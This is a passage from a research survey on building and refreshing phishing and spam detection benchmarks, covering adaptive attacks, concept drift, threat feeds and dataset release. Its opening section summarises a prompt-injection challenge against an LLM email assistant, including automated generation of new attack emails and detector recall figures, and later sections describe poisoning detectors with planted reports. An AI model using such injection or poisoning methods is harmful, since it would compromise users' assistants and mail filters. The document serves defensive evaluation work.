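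Before the second phase, the researchers strengthened the defences and added a list that blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, so participants had to find new ones. Afterwards they ran all the emails that had triggered the assistant, 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second, through old and new versions of the detectors:

| Detector | Recall, first-phase attacks | Recall, second-phase attacks |
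|---|---:|---:|
| Text classifier, old version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, new version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The text classifier's results show how a fixed test set can hide weakness against new attacks. The update raised the classifier's recall on the first-phase attacks from 60.4% to 67.8%, which would have looked like steady progress to a tester who had only those attacks. But the updated version caught only 48.7% of the attacks that people wrote afterwards, less than the old version had caught in the first phase.

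All three versions of TaskTracker, by contrast, caught more of the second-phase attacks than of the first-phase ones, so the later attacks were not harder for every defence to detect. Their wording was harder to recognise, but they disrupted the model's internal state more. However, Abdelnabi and colleagues changed six parts of the defence at once, and they warn that nobody can tell how much each change contributed.

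With GPT-4o-mini and all the defences combined, no submission in the second phase succeeded. But when the researchers applied the challenge settings to 1,000 legitimate Enron emails, 10% of them were flagged by at least one defence, too many for an ordinary mail system to use the combination at those settings.

### Retraining on the attacks a filter catches

Some defences need adaptation data to work at all. elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024), in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, propose a spam filter that keeps learning from attacks on itself:

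1. The filter classifies incoming mail as usual.
2. A second model examines the mail offline and picks out messages that someone seems to have altered to fool the filter.
3. At intervals, the filter trains on those messages with their correct labels.
4. During this training, a penalty discourages changes to the parts of the filter that matter most for older mail, so that it does not forget what it already knew.

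They tested the method on Enron mail combined with spam. Their filter was 98% accurate on ordinary test mail but only 69.7% accurate on a test set that included altered messages. After three rounds of retraining with the penalty, it reached 88.0% on that set. Simpler retraining without the penalty reached 96.4%, but accuracy on the original training mail fell from 99.6% to as low as 97.8%. The paper calls the difference between the two methods insignificant because their confidence intervals mostly overlap. However, the reported averages and standard deviations imply intervals after the third round of roughly 95% to 98% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it, which do not overlap. The penalty seems to help the filter retain what it learned from earlier mail but make it learn less about new attacks.

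The experiment also doesn't test how attackers respond to the retrained filter. ACAT is meant to learn from attacks that the filter encounters in use, but all 505 altered messages came from TextFooler, a program that replaces words with others of similar meaning. TextFooler produced these messages by attacking the original filter, and the retraining sessions used portions of them. The improvement therefore shows that the filter can learn patterns in one program's attacks. A test of adaptation would run TextFooler again on the filter after each session and record whether the program needed more queries or changed more words.

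The second model's accuracy of 96.4% may also be too high. To balance the classes, elShehaby and colleagues duplicated messages, which increased the set from 1,010 to 1,264. The description suggests that they split it into training and test parts afterwards. If so, some test messages were exact copies of training messages.

Other results suggest that retraining helps less against a wider range of attacks. *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (2020) found that adversarial training reduced the success rate of its attack on link classifiers by only 6% on average. The text-message study in the previous section found a substantial gap when the test used a kind of alteration absent from training.

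A filter that learns from incoming mail also lets attackers manipulate its training data. Li and colleagues tested an attack that plants messages among the spam reports a detector trains on, so that the detector blocks a chosen organisation's legitimate texts. Altering 1% of the spam gave the attack a success rate of up to 54%, while the detector's overall accuracy barely changed. A log for a system like ACAT should therefore record which messages entered each round of training, so that developers can find and remove planted ones.

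### Was it a reaction to the defence?

The attacks in the ACAT study came from a program, and those in the contests came from volunteers who wanted to win. Criminals may behave differently. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, while much of the research assumes elaborate algorithms. Failed attempts also carry no penalty in a contest, whereas a phisher who sends hundreds of test messages may lose the accounts and domains used to send them. A benchmark should mark each log entry as simulated, from a contest or observed in use, and report results for each group separately.

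Researchers have observed examples of evasion. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every layer of the companies' security. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites a collection of more than 9,000 phishing sites that a commercial detector missed, 100 of which are available to other researchers. These are valuable test cases, but they don't show whether the attackers adapted to the defences. A message may get through because the attacker studied the filter, or because the filter was already bad at catching that kind of message. To know which, we would need earlier versions of the message.

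Changes over time are just as ambiguous. Li and colleagues trained a detector on the old UCI text messages and found that it caught 99% of the spam in that dataset, but less than 80% of spam from 2018 to 2023. The spammers had never faced this research model, so they cannot have been reacting to it. They may have been reacting to other filters, or just selling different things. Similarly, the rise of Word files in QR code phishing between March and June 2026 could be a response to better scanning of PDFs, but Microsoft's monthly totals are not enough to confirm it.

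Different causes should leave different traces:

| Possible cause | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| A new defence | The change starts after the defence does, is strongest where the defence is in use, and affects the feature that it checks |
| A new phishing kit | Unrelated senders change at about the same time, their pages share code, and recipients with and without the defence see the same change |
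| The season | The same change happened in the same months of earlier years |

The best evidence usually comes from comparing a provider that changed its defences with a similar one that didn't. Suppose a mail provider starts blocking HTML attachments in March. Among phishing emails sent to its customers, the share with a PDF rises from 10% to 30%. At a similar provider that changed nothing, the share rises from 10% to 24%. The new rule would explain about 6 points of the 20-point rise, and something else, such as a new phishing kit, the other 14. If the same attackers target both providers and send everyone the same emails, the true effect could be larger, because the second provider's customers would also receive the attackers' response to the rule.

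Both providers would have to count emails before filtering them. Filtering out emails with HTML attachments would raise the share with PDFs among those that reach inboxes, even if no attacker had changed anything.

Evidence from a single campaign can be even more convincing. An attacker might send a few emails with HTML attachments to an account on the protected service, stop when they fail to arrive, change only the attachment and then send thousands. If the provider can link these emails through the sending server or a shared landing page, it can tell which variant came from which and the order of events. If the attacker returns to HTML attachments after the provider drops the rule blocking them, the rule very likely prompted the original change.

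### When the defence changes

Adaptation logs can go out of date as soon as developers replace the detector. For example, the method that won the 2021 contest earned only a quarter of the available points a year later.

A new type of defence can make an old log of attacks almost irrelevant. Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *PiMRef*, describe a detector that identifies who the sender claims to be, looks up that organisation's official email domains, and raises an alarm if the email comes from a different domain and asks the recipient to do something. It relies little on whether the wording is suspicious, and it uses OCR to read the text from an image of the email, so invisible characters have no effect. We would therefore learn little about how to beat it from thousands of logged variants with substituted words or hidden characters. An attacker would more likely use a hacked account at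 the real organisation or avoid claiming any identity, as in "Hi, are you available?". Liu and colleagues exclude both from the attacks that PiMRef is meant to stop. A high score on an old log, though accurate for the attacks in it, would thus be a misleading guide to how the detector handles later ones.

The usual reply is that testers can keep the attack procedure and run it again on the new detector. Gao and colleagues did roughly this by hand. They tried the old method, saw where it failed and changed it, which raised their score from 20 to 46. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried an automated version, in which the language model GPT-5.4 summarised the successful second-phase attacks as 12 general techniques and then wrote 500 new emails based on them. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini, a small model from 2026, and 10 against GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The program did not revise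 the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

However, an automated rerun can miss a new detector's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that such attacks cannot be fully automated because each defence requires its own adjustments. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had earlier defeated seven of nine defences from a single conference, using techniques designed for the particular way those defences blocked standard attacks. A successful rerun therefore proves that the new detector has a weakness, but a failed one may mean either that the detector is robust or that the procedure is wrong for it.

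A benchmark can deal with this by publishing the procedure along with the log, including the attack software, the query limit, the type of feedback and the instructions for human participants. Developers could then rerun the automated part for every new version of a detector and hold a contest with human attackers less often, perhaps once a year or whenever a new type of defence appears. The full log contains working variants that would also help real phishers, so access to it needs some control.

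The old variants are still worth running because they take almost no time to test and can show whether an update has brought back a weakness that an earlier version had fixed. In the repeated game that Dalvi and colleagues simulated, words the spammer had discarded became effective again every second round.

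## How attacks change over time, and how to test for it

Adaptation logs cover only attackers whom somebody was watching. Most change happens without a log, and a detector can lose accuracy whether or not anyone was reacting to it. This drift has three possible components:

- **The mix of attacks changes.** Phone scams might grow from a tenth of all phishing to half of it while each scam stays the same.
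- **The wording or form of an attack changes.** Fake account warnings might start to mention cloud storage instead of a full mailbox.
- **Legitimate messages change.** For example, a detector that has never seen a one-time password may flag the first ones that a bank sends.

Changes in attacks mostly affect recall, whereas changes in legitimate messages affect the false positive rate. Several changes can overlap. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper on spam as a data-mining problem, describes spam as a mixture of constant, periodic and episodic patterns. The words "Nigeria" and "assistance", for instance, became strong signs of spam only when a particular scam appeared. The paper found no standard dataset for studying real drift and suggested creating one by collecting spam over a long period.

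### Why a random split hides drift

Suppose a collection has 9,000 phishing emails from 2024 that ask the recipient to follow a link and 1,000 from 2025 that ask for a phone call. A random 80/20 split puts about 800 of the phone scams in the training set, but someone training a detector at the end of 2024 would have had none. New vocabulary and new kinds of legitimate message also end up in the training set, because a random split gives them about the same share of the training and test sets.

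Splitting by date helps only if the data covers enough time. As *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out, a single snapshot cannot show drift however researchers split it. The same review warns against preparing the whole dataset before splitting it. In a word-frequency detector, doing so would let test messages influence the choice of words the detector tracks, which could then include a word that became common only in the test period.

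### What changed in phishing emails from 2015 to 2025

Park and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on real phishing. Their corpus of reported emails starts in June 2025, so they added the Nazario emails from 2015 to 2025 and classified both with the same language model and categories. They tracked two themes that were common throughout the period, fake invoices and account warnings.

The share of Nazario's invoice emails that asked the recipient to phone or use a messaging service rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Requests to open an attachment rose from 5.4% to 26.2% between 2017 and 2018. Links were still the most common request in 2024, at 54.1%, but fell to 33.6% in 2025, when phone and messaging requests overtook them for the first time. In the newer corpus, from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), 59% of invoice emails ask for a call or message.

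In every year from 2015 to 2025, between 90.2% and 98.7% of account warnings asked the recipient to follow a link, but their vocabulary changed. Older emails used words such as "mailbox", "server" and "incoming", while those in the APWG corpus are more likely to mention "cloud", "photos", "storage" and "deleted".

A shift in the mix of requests can lower recall even if each kind of request is as easy to detect as before. Suppose a detector catches 70% of invoice emails that ask for a call or message and 98% of all others. Its recall would be 96.1% with Nazario's 2015 mix and 84.9% with the 2025 mix. A benchmark should therefore publish recall for each kind of request. If overall recall falls while these figures stay constant, the mix has changed. If these figures also fall, the attacks have probably changed in wording or form.

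### Separating time from source

Nazario is one collector's archive, while APWG gathers reports from many organisations. A difference between older Nazario emails and recent APWG emails could therefore reflect the source instead of the date. To estimate the effect of the source, Park and colleagues compared emails from 2025, the only year both corpora cover.

They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions are from their average and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap (using logarithms to base 2). These are the results for the requests in the emails:

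| Comparison | Account warnings | Invoices |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nazario 2025 and APWG 2025 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Nazario, average change between consecutive years | 0.012 | 0.089 |
| Nazario, 2024 and 2025 | at most 0.022 | 0.255 |

For invoices, the rise from 6.7% in 2024 to 46.9% in 2025 is about eight times the difference between the sources. Both figures come from Nazario, so a difference between the two corpora cannot have caused the rise. A change in which emails reached the Nazario archive could have caused it, but the similar 2025 results from APWG make that less likely. For account warnings, the difference between sources is at least as large as any change from one year to the next, so there is little sign of a real change in the request.

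The comparison has some limits. The source differences in the table include an adjustment for requests to open an attachment, and APWG's 2025 emails cover only June to December. Some of the yearly samples may also be small. The percentages for invoice emails in 2017 and 2018 are consistent with samples of 37 and 42 emails, although larger samples could produce the same figures.

The evidence for the change in vocabulary is weaker because Park and colleagues compared Nazario's emails from 2015 to 2024 with the APWG corpus. They kept words whose frequency differed by at least five percentage points, in the same direction, in at least five of the ten years. A permanent difference between the two sources could easily pass this test. But Nazario's 2025 emails were closer in vocabulary to APWG's than Nazario's emails from any earlier year, which suggests that at least some of the change happened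 over time. Comparing Nazario's 2025 emails with its earlier ones would be a cleaner test.

### A text-message detector that seemed unaffected

Salman and colleagues report a much more encouraging result for SMS. They tested the BERT detector from their study of altered spam, as it was before adversarial training, on Smishtank, a collection of smishing messages published in 2024. After they removed duplicates and entries without a malicious label, the detector caught 910 of the remaining 913 messages (99.7%). They conclude that it generalises to recent smishing even though much of its training data is old.

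However, the test leaves little time for drift. Salman and colleagues date their training data from 2012 to 2024, so it may include messages from the same year as the test. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) dates what appears to be the same collection from 2012 to 2023, so the end date is uncertain. Even if the data ends in 2023, the gap between training and test messages could be a year or less.

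The two sets also contain similar scams. For each Smishtank message, the researchers found the most similar spam message in their own dataset, using a language model that represents a message's meaning as a list of numbers. The median similarity was 0.669, where 1 means identical. About 93% of the messages scored above 0.5 and 15% above 0.8. Near-copies do not explain the result, because even if all three misses were among the roughly 777 messages at or below 0.8, the detector would have caught 99.6% of those. It also caught at least 58 of the 61 least similar messages. But a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret without a comparison to legitimate messages, since a genuine delivery notice might also score above 0.5 when compared with a fake one.

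Like the Nazario corpus, Smishtank has no legitimate messages, so the test cannot reveal false alarms. This is a serious problem because most of the legitimate training messages appear to come from collections released in 2012 and 2015, while most of the spam appears to date from 2018 to 2021. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat recent vocabulary as a sign of spam. It would then do very well on Smishtank but flag many legitimate messages from 2024.

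A detector can fail badly on unfamiliar legitimate text. Li and colleagues tested their multilingual SMS detector on a set that included many ordinary tweets as stand-ins for legitimate messages. It caught 99.2% of the spam but flagged 70.8% of the legitimate items. After they trained a new version with tweets included, recall was 96.4% and the false positive rate was 0.7%. Tweets differ from text messages, so the 70.8% figure is not an estimate for real SMS traffic. But a test on spam alone would have favoured the first version, despite its high false positive rate.

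### Tests with a longer gap

Other studies trained detectors on messages from one period and tested them on messages from a later one. Salman and Basta did this with text messages and found that their conventional detectors did drastically worse on the later ones. Performance dropped much less for Mixtral, an open language model from December 2023 that they fine-tuned on the older messages. Li and colleagues trained SMS detectors on spam up to a chosen year, such as 2015 or 2018, and found that those trained on more recent data lost less recall on later spam. Both results are consistent with the high score on Smishtank, where the training data was almost as recent as the test data.

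As with GPT-4 on the SpamAssassin mail, part of Mixtral's advantage may come from web text in its original training data, which probably covers the period of the newer messages. A strict test over time needs messages newer than both the original training data and the fine-tuning data.

*DRIFT* (2026) gives more detailed results for malicious web domains, specifically those that malware generates automatically to contact its operators. The researchers trained three existing detectors on data from one year and tested them on later years up to 2025, with 1.5 million malicious and 1.5 million legitimate domains in each dataset. The detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial portion of later malicious domains. Those trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years. Phishing messages may change at a different speed, since these domains are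 generated by algorithms rather than written by people.

*Evaluating and Combating the Impact of Concept Drift* (2026) creates drift scenarios from phishing datasets. Researchers can control the change and compare defences against it, but they cannot use these scenarios to measure how quickly real attacks change.

### Three rules for time-ordered tests

The most influential rules for such tests come from research on Android malware. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set three requirements:

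1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. Within each test period, malicious and legitimate items must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malicious items in the test must be close to their share in real use.

They tried out the rules on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. For the properly ordered test, they trained on 2014 and tested on the next two years. The table gives F1 scores for two published detectors:

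| Choice of training and test apps | Linear classifier | Random forest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random split, repeated ten times | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware in time order, legitimate apps from other dates | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Everything in time order | 0.58 | 0.32 |

(A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.)

When only the malware was in date order and the legitimate apps came from different dates, a detector could tell the two classes apart by features of newer Android versions, and both scores were much higher than in the proper test. Phishing datasets that pair Enron mail with recent attacks have the same problem. PhreshPhish does follow the first rule by testing on its latest pages.

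Breaking the third rule can hide drift almost completely. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested the random forest on data that was 90% malware, its F1 was 0.96 even with the data in time order, compared with 0.32 at 10% malware.

The rules also apply to choices made after training, such as the detector's threshold. Developers have to set it using messages from before the test period. If they choose the threshold that works best on the test messages, they are using information an operator would not have had.

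The sender writes the date in an email's main header and can falsify it, so a benchmark should use the time recorded by the receiving mail server where possible. Feeds and archives may record only when someone reported or added a message, which can be much later than when it arrived.

### The area-under-time score

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a score called area under time, or AUT, to summarise performance over several test periods. It averages each pair of neighbouring results and then takes the mean of those averages:

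AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ (k = 1 to N − 1) (fₖ + fₖ₊₁) ÷ 2

Here N is the number of periods and fₖ is the recall, precision or F1 in period k. Suppose a detector's recall in four successive quarters is 0.98, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.80. The averages of neighbouring quarters are 0.96, 0.92 and 0.85, and their mean is 0.91.

Very different detectors can have the same score:

| Detector | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | AUT |
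|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

An operator who can retrain every quarter might prefer A or C, which start well. One who can retrain only once a year would probably prefer B, since C misses 44% of attacks in the last quarter. D is unusual but possible, for example if an old type of attack becomes common again. A benchmark should therefore report the full curve along with the AUT.

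In the malware results, for example, a neural network had a higher AUT for F1 over 24 months than the linear classifier (0.64 vs. 0.58), but the linear classifier was better in the first few months. Performance doesn't always decline steadily. In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android malware for studying drift, detectors trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 did much worse in 2017 than in 2016, then partly recovered from 2019 to 2022. A test that ended in 2017 would have suggested that performance would keep falling.

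Retraining may not remove these swings. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) found that even retrained malware detectors may not perform consistently over time. A benchmark can include one performance curve for a detector that is never retrained and another for the same detector retrained at fixed intervals using only earlier messages. The gap between the curves would show how much retraining helps.

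Benchmarks that report recall over time should also report the false positive rate for the same periods. If new legitimate messages start to resemble what a detector learned as spam, its recall can stay at 0.91 all year while it blocks more and more legitimate mail.

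## Refreshing the dataset from threat intelligence and releasing it

A benchmark can keep up with drift only if its developers keep adding recent messages. They usually get new attacks from threat intelligence feeds, which continually supply reported malicious messages, addresses or campaigns. PhishTank, OpenPhish, APWG's eCrime eXchange and the security company Netcraft list the addresses of phishing pages. People in the UK can forward suspicious texts to their phone company at 7726, and anyone can submit them to the website Smishtank.

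| Source | Content | Who checks it | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishTank | web address, time of report, link to a screenshot | other users, by voting | free download, restrictive licence |
| OpenPhish | web address, imitated brand, language, hosting details | OpenPhish | paid, with a programme for academics |
| APWG | web addresses and reported emails | APWG and its members | data-sharing agreement |
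| Netcraft | web addresses | Netcraft | commercial |
| 7726 | forwarded texts | phone companies | apparently no public download |
| Smishtank | submitted texts | the researchers who run it | public dataset |

The delay depends partly on whether a feed verifies addresses before or after listing them. According to *PhishLang* (2024), PhishTank lists a report immediately and labels it after a vote, while OpenPhish verifies an address before listing it. PhishTank's download files contain only verified entries, so anyone who relies on them has to wait for the vote, and the page may be offline by then. OpenPhish refreshes its paid feed every five minutes.

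Lists of web addresses leave out the messages that led people to the pages, and they miss attacks that have no page. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that the email security company Cofense classed 18% of the malicious emails it identified in 2025 as conversational. These emails ask the recipient to reply or carry out a routine business task. An email benchmark therefore needs reported emails as well as reported web addresses.

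Feed sizes are easy to misread when the collection periods differ. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) list 2.18 million addresses from APWG, collected over 39 months, and 115,804 from OpenPhish and 5,579 from PhishTank, each collected over five months. The monthly averages are roughly 55,000, 23,000 and 1,100 addresses.

Feeds also copy from one another. phishunt, a free feed that one researcher runs, lists OpenPhish, PhishTank and Google Safe Browsing among its sources in its *full AI reference*. Lim and colleagues combined APWG's list with six other feeds, including phishunt. The six had 682,327 listings between them but added only 109,432 new addresses, so about 84% of the listings were repeats. An address that appears in four feeds may have been checked only once, and one mistaken report can spread to all four.

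### Attacks that nobody has noticed

A feed contains only attacks that someone has noticed, so it is less likely to include those that fool both filters and people. A robustness benchmark needs these attacks most.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 attacks are crude and 200 are evasive, and people report half of the crude ones and a tenth of the evasive ones. The feed then has 400 crude attacks and 20 evasive ones, so evasive attacks make up about 5% of it instead of 20%. A detector that catches 98% of crude attacks and 60% of evasive ones would have a recall of 96.2% on the feed but only 90.4% on all the attacks.

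*A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (2022) found a large gap of this kind. It compared phishing pages on attackers' own sites with pages on free hosting services, where anyone can publish under the service's domain:

| Blocklist | Own site: share listed | Own site: median delay | Free hosting: share listed | Free hosting: median delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
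| PhishTank | 17.4% | 2 h 30 min | 4.1% | 7 h 11 min |
| OpenPhish | 30.5% | 2 h 21 min | 11.7% | 13 h 20 min |
| Google Safe Browsing | 74.2% | 51 min | 18.4% | 6 h |

These figures are several years old, and feeds now contain many pages on free hosting. In August 2025, the most common domains in the phishing addresses that Dalton and colleagues collected included Vercel and Blogspot, which both host pages for the public. Such pages may still be under-represented, because the number in a feed doesn't show how many the feed missed.

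Comparing a feed with an outside source gives a rough idea of the feed's coverage. *Evaluating the effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter* (2021) looked up confirmed phishing addresses that Twitter users had reported and found only 13% of them in OpenPhish and 4% in PhishTank. These percentages would estimate each feed's coverage if the Twitter reports were a random sample of all phishing, but Twitter users miss some kinds of phishing too.

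Coverage also depends on who bothers to report. The researchers behind *PhishLang* reported the pages that blocklists had missed, and detection then rose considerably. Well-known targets may also get more attention. In the data from Lim and colleagues, the median delay between an attacker registering a domain and a feed listing it was 16.3 days, but for imitations of the US Postal Service and the Russian online shop Ozon it was less than a day and a half. (Attackers may wait before using a domain, so the attacks themselves may have gone unlisted for less time.)

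Developers cannot correct the bias by giving evasive attacks more weight, because nobody knows what share of these attacks people report. Developers can instead add sources that miss different attacks, such as emails that employees reported after the company's filters let them through, and publish recall separately for each source.

A benchmark drawn from PhishTank also cannot fairly test a detector that looks up links in PhishTank. The detector would find every address there, including those that were not yet listed when the attack arrived. Excluding PhishTank's own entries is not enough, since other feeds copy them. Benchmark developers should save the lookup results when they capture each attack and give every detector the same results.

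### A refresh cycle

A new release might come out every six months. The work for each one has eight steps:

1. Collect reports from the same feeds as last time, and record which feed supplied each item and when. If the mix of feeds changes, recall can change even though attackers are doing nothing new.
2. Save the original message, the landing page and the lookup results within minutes, as the PhreshPhish system does for pages. OpenPhish's database goes back at most 180 days, so developers who rely on it to fill gaps later may find that the entries have gone.
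3. Group the messages by campaign and keep only a few from each.
4. Have people check a random sample from each feed without seeing its label.
5. Collect legitimate messages from the same weeks. This is harder than it sounds: Dalton and colleagues had periods in which they collected phishing pages but no legitimate ones.
6. Compare the new messages with earlier releases. Remove near-copies, and report any changes in the mix of languages, attachments and requests.
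7. Set aside a sealed part that nobody outside the project sees, and run the detectors on it.
8. Publish the rest with a version number and a list of changes.

The fourth step can reveal large differences between sources. Li and colleagues checked 200 posts from each platform in their collection of spam texts from social media. Of the images their software had classified as screenshots of spam, 97.8% on Twitter and 93.3% on Weibo actually were. If those rates hold for the whole collection, roughly 3,500 of its 76,577 messages are not spam. That is tolerable for training, but in a test set it would lower the score of a detector that correctly lets harmless messages through.

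### Grouping messages by campaign

Removing identical messages or addresses does little to reduce repetition. Cofense found that 76% of the links that began an attack in 2025 appeared only once across its customers' mail, but 94% of those links used infrastructure it had already seen.

After Park and colleagues removed exact duplicates from a collection of extortion emails, 7,606 emails that demanded cryptocurrency contained a valid wallet address, but there were only 2,539 different addresses. One address appeared in 465 emails, so a detector that recognises that campaign would get credit for about 6% of the 7,606.

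Shared wallet addresses, phone numbers and page code are all useful for grouping, but none is sufficient alone. Most of the emails demanding Litecoin had a new wallet address, so grouping by wallet would split one campaign into hundreds. Grouping by something too common would merge unrelated campaigns. All pages on Vercel, for example, share a domain but belong to many unrelated attackers.

It is safest to group messages into one campaign only if they share one very specific feature, such as the same wallet, or several weaker ones, such as similar wording and the same server. Developers should publish the group numbers and the original size of each group. Users can then count each campaign once or weight it by the number of messages people received.

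### False reports from attackers

Anyone who can report a message can try to corrupt the dataset. A detector trained on planted reports that mention a brand can learn to block the brand's legitimate messages. An attacker can either report harmless messages that contain the brand name or add the name to real spam and report that.

Harmless messages reported as phishing do more damage in a test set than real spam with an added brand name, because the spam still has the correct label. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 "phishing" messages are genuine bank alerts that an attacker has reported. A detector that catches 95% of the real attacks and lets all the alerts through would have a measured recall of 90.3%. A worse detector that blocks everything from the bank would get credit for all 50. The spam with an added brand name is still a problem for training, because a human reviewer would approve it there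 too.

Li and colleagues suggest using a list of brand names to clean reports before training. Deleting every report that mentions a bank would remove many of the attacks that matter most, so a benchmark should use such a list only to select messages for closer review. A reviewer can then check whether the link leads to the bank's own domain and whether the bank sent the text.

Limiting the number of reports per account also helps. The messages in the social media collection came from 60,941 accounts, an average of about 1.3 per account. With a limit of two per account, an attacker would need nearly 400 accounts to supply 1% of a collection that size. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker may control hundreds of accounts, so the limit makes the attack harder but does not prevent it.

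### Anchor sets and versions

An anchor set is a part of the test data that stays the same in every version. Suppose a detector's recall was 95% on both last year's release and its anchor set, but is 89% on this year's new attacks. If its recall on the anchor set is still 95% at the same threshold, the drop is due to harder attacks and not a change in the detector. Without an anchor set, an update to the detector or a fault in the scoring software could also explain the drop.

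Other combinations have different explanations:

| Anchor set last year | Anchor set this year | New attacks | Likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 95% | 95% | 89% | the new attacks are harder for this detector |
| 95% | 89% | 89% | the detector, its threshold or the scoring software has changed |
| 95% | 99% | 89% | the detector's developers may have trained it on the anchor set |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | the new attacks are about as hard as the old ones |

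Attacks in a refreshed dataset may be harder because the developers added a feed with more difficult material, rather than because attackers have improved. The developers should therefore keep the feeds constant or score each one separately.

The anchor set also needs its own score. Pooling 1,000 anchor attacks with 1,000 new ones would give a recall of 92% in the first row and hide half of the drop. The anchor set should also include legitimate messages, because an update can raise the false positive rate without affecting recall.

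To keep the test the same, the anchor set needs saved pages and lookup results as well as the original files, because the results of live link lookups change from year to year. When someone finds a wrong label in the anchor set, developers should issue a corrected version and recalculate the old scores, or exclude that message from both sides of the comparison.

The dataset needs saved copies of its material because links can stop working. When Li and colleagues searched Twitter again for the period that the earlier SpamHunter project had covered, they missed 6,017 of its messages, more than a quarter of the collection, mainly because the posts no longer existed. An anchor set made of links would have shrunk by a similar amount, probably unevenly. But people may have deleted those posts to protect their privacy, so a dataset that keeps copies needs a way for them to request removal.

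### When old attacks should leave the main score

The main score is meant to measure how well a detector handles current attacks, but there is no agreed age at which an attack stops being current. Different scams also change at different speeds, as the Nazario emails showed.

A reasonable design bases the main score on attacks from the latest 12 months and moves older ones to an archive with a separate score. This archives some examples of scams that are still in use, but recent examples of the same scams will still count toward the main score. A fixed period also stops developers from choosing which attacks to drop after seeing the results. The archive is useful because old tricks can work again once detectors no longer check for them.

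Benchmark maintainers should remove messages from the main score early if their labels have leaked. They should also exclude the anchor set from that score, because detector developers have had longer to study those messages than any others.

### How test messages get into training data

Publishing a benchmark makes it less useful for testing language models. Companies train these models on large amounts of web text, which may include the dataset, copies of it and papers that quote its messages. A model trained on a message labeled "phishing" may reproduce the label instead of classifying the message by its content. Even without the label, training on a campaign's wording can make similar messages more familiar to the model.

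OpenPhish advertises its database as possible training or validation data for AI systems. A company that trains a detector on this database and then tests it on a benchmark built from OpenPhish URLs may unknowingly be testing on its own training data.

Using test emails newer than a model's training data gives some protection against overlap between the two. If the developers stopped collecting training data in March, it cannot include a phishing email written in June. But the June email may be a close copy of one from January, and many companies do not publish the exact date when they stopped collecting data. A model with web search may also find the published label during the test, so testers should switch off web search or restrict it to saved pages.

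Developers can measure the effect by randomly splitting one collection in half before the first release, publishing one half and keeping the other private. The halves come from the same sources and months, so they should be equally difficult apart from chance. If a later model catches 99% of the public attacks and 93% of the private ones, the six-point gap suggests that the model was exposed to the public half or close copies of it. If it catches 95% of both, there is no sign of a problem.

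Testing a commercial model on the sealed half means sending the messages to the company that runs it. Park and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that it does not train on API data by default but may keep the data for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse. Developers therefore have to trust the company's terms or replace the sealed messages after a few rounds of testing.

### Why legitimate mail is the hardest part to share

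Threat intelligence feeds supply only attacks. Legitimate messages have to come from people who agree to share their correspondence, which includes messages from others who never agreed. Li and colleagues had 79,674 spam texts but only 7,717 legitimate ones, all from two collections dated 2012 and 2015. They consider it impractical to collect ordinary texts from users' phones. Generated messages avoid this difficulty but can add artificial patterns.

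Removing personal details makes a dataset easier to share but can distort the test results. A detector might use the fact that the sender knows the recipient's name, refers to a real project or has written before. If developers replace every name with "[NAME]", the detector can't tell whether the sender knew the recipient's name. If they replace names only in legitimate mail, the placeholder reveals which messages are legitimate.

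Dalton and colleagues took a different approach with web pages. One language model looked for people's names in legitimate web addresses, another judged whether each name belonged to a public figure, and the researchers deleted the page if it did not. They did not do this for phishing pages, partly because contact details there may help detection. The deletions protect privacy, but a private person's name in an address can now be a sign of phishing, as a question mark can.

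A better method for email is to replace each name in both classes with an invented one throughout the message, including the headers, attachments and file names. Developers have to replace company names and their domains together. Otherwise a genuine email from a renamed company would seem to come from the wrong domain, and a detector that checks the sender's identity would flag it. Whoever holds the original mail can run a few detectors on both versions and publish the difference in scores to show how much redaction has changed the test.

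### Who should have access

Dataset holders have four main options:

| Arrangement | Who can read the messages | What outsiders can check | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | anyone | the messages, labels and scores | the holder cannot take the data back |
| Vetted access | approved researchers | the same, after approval | some qualified people cannot get in |
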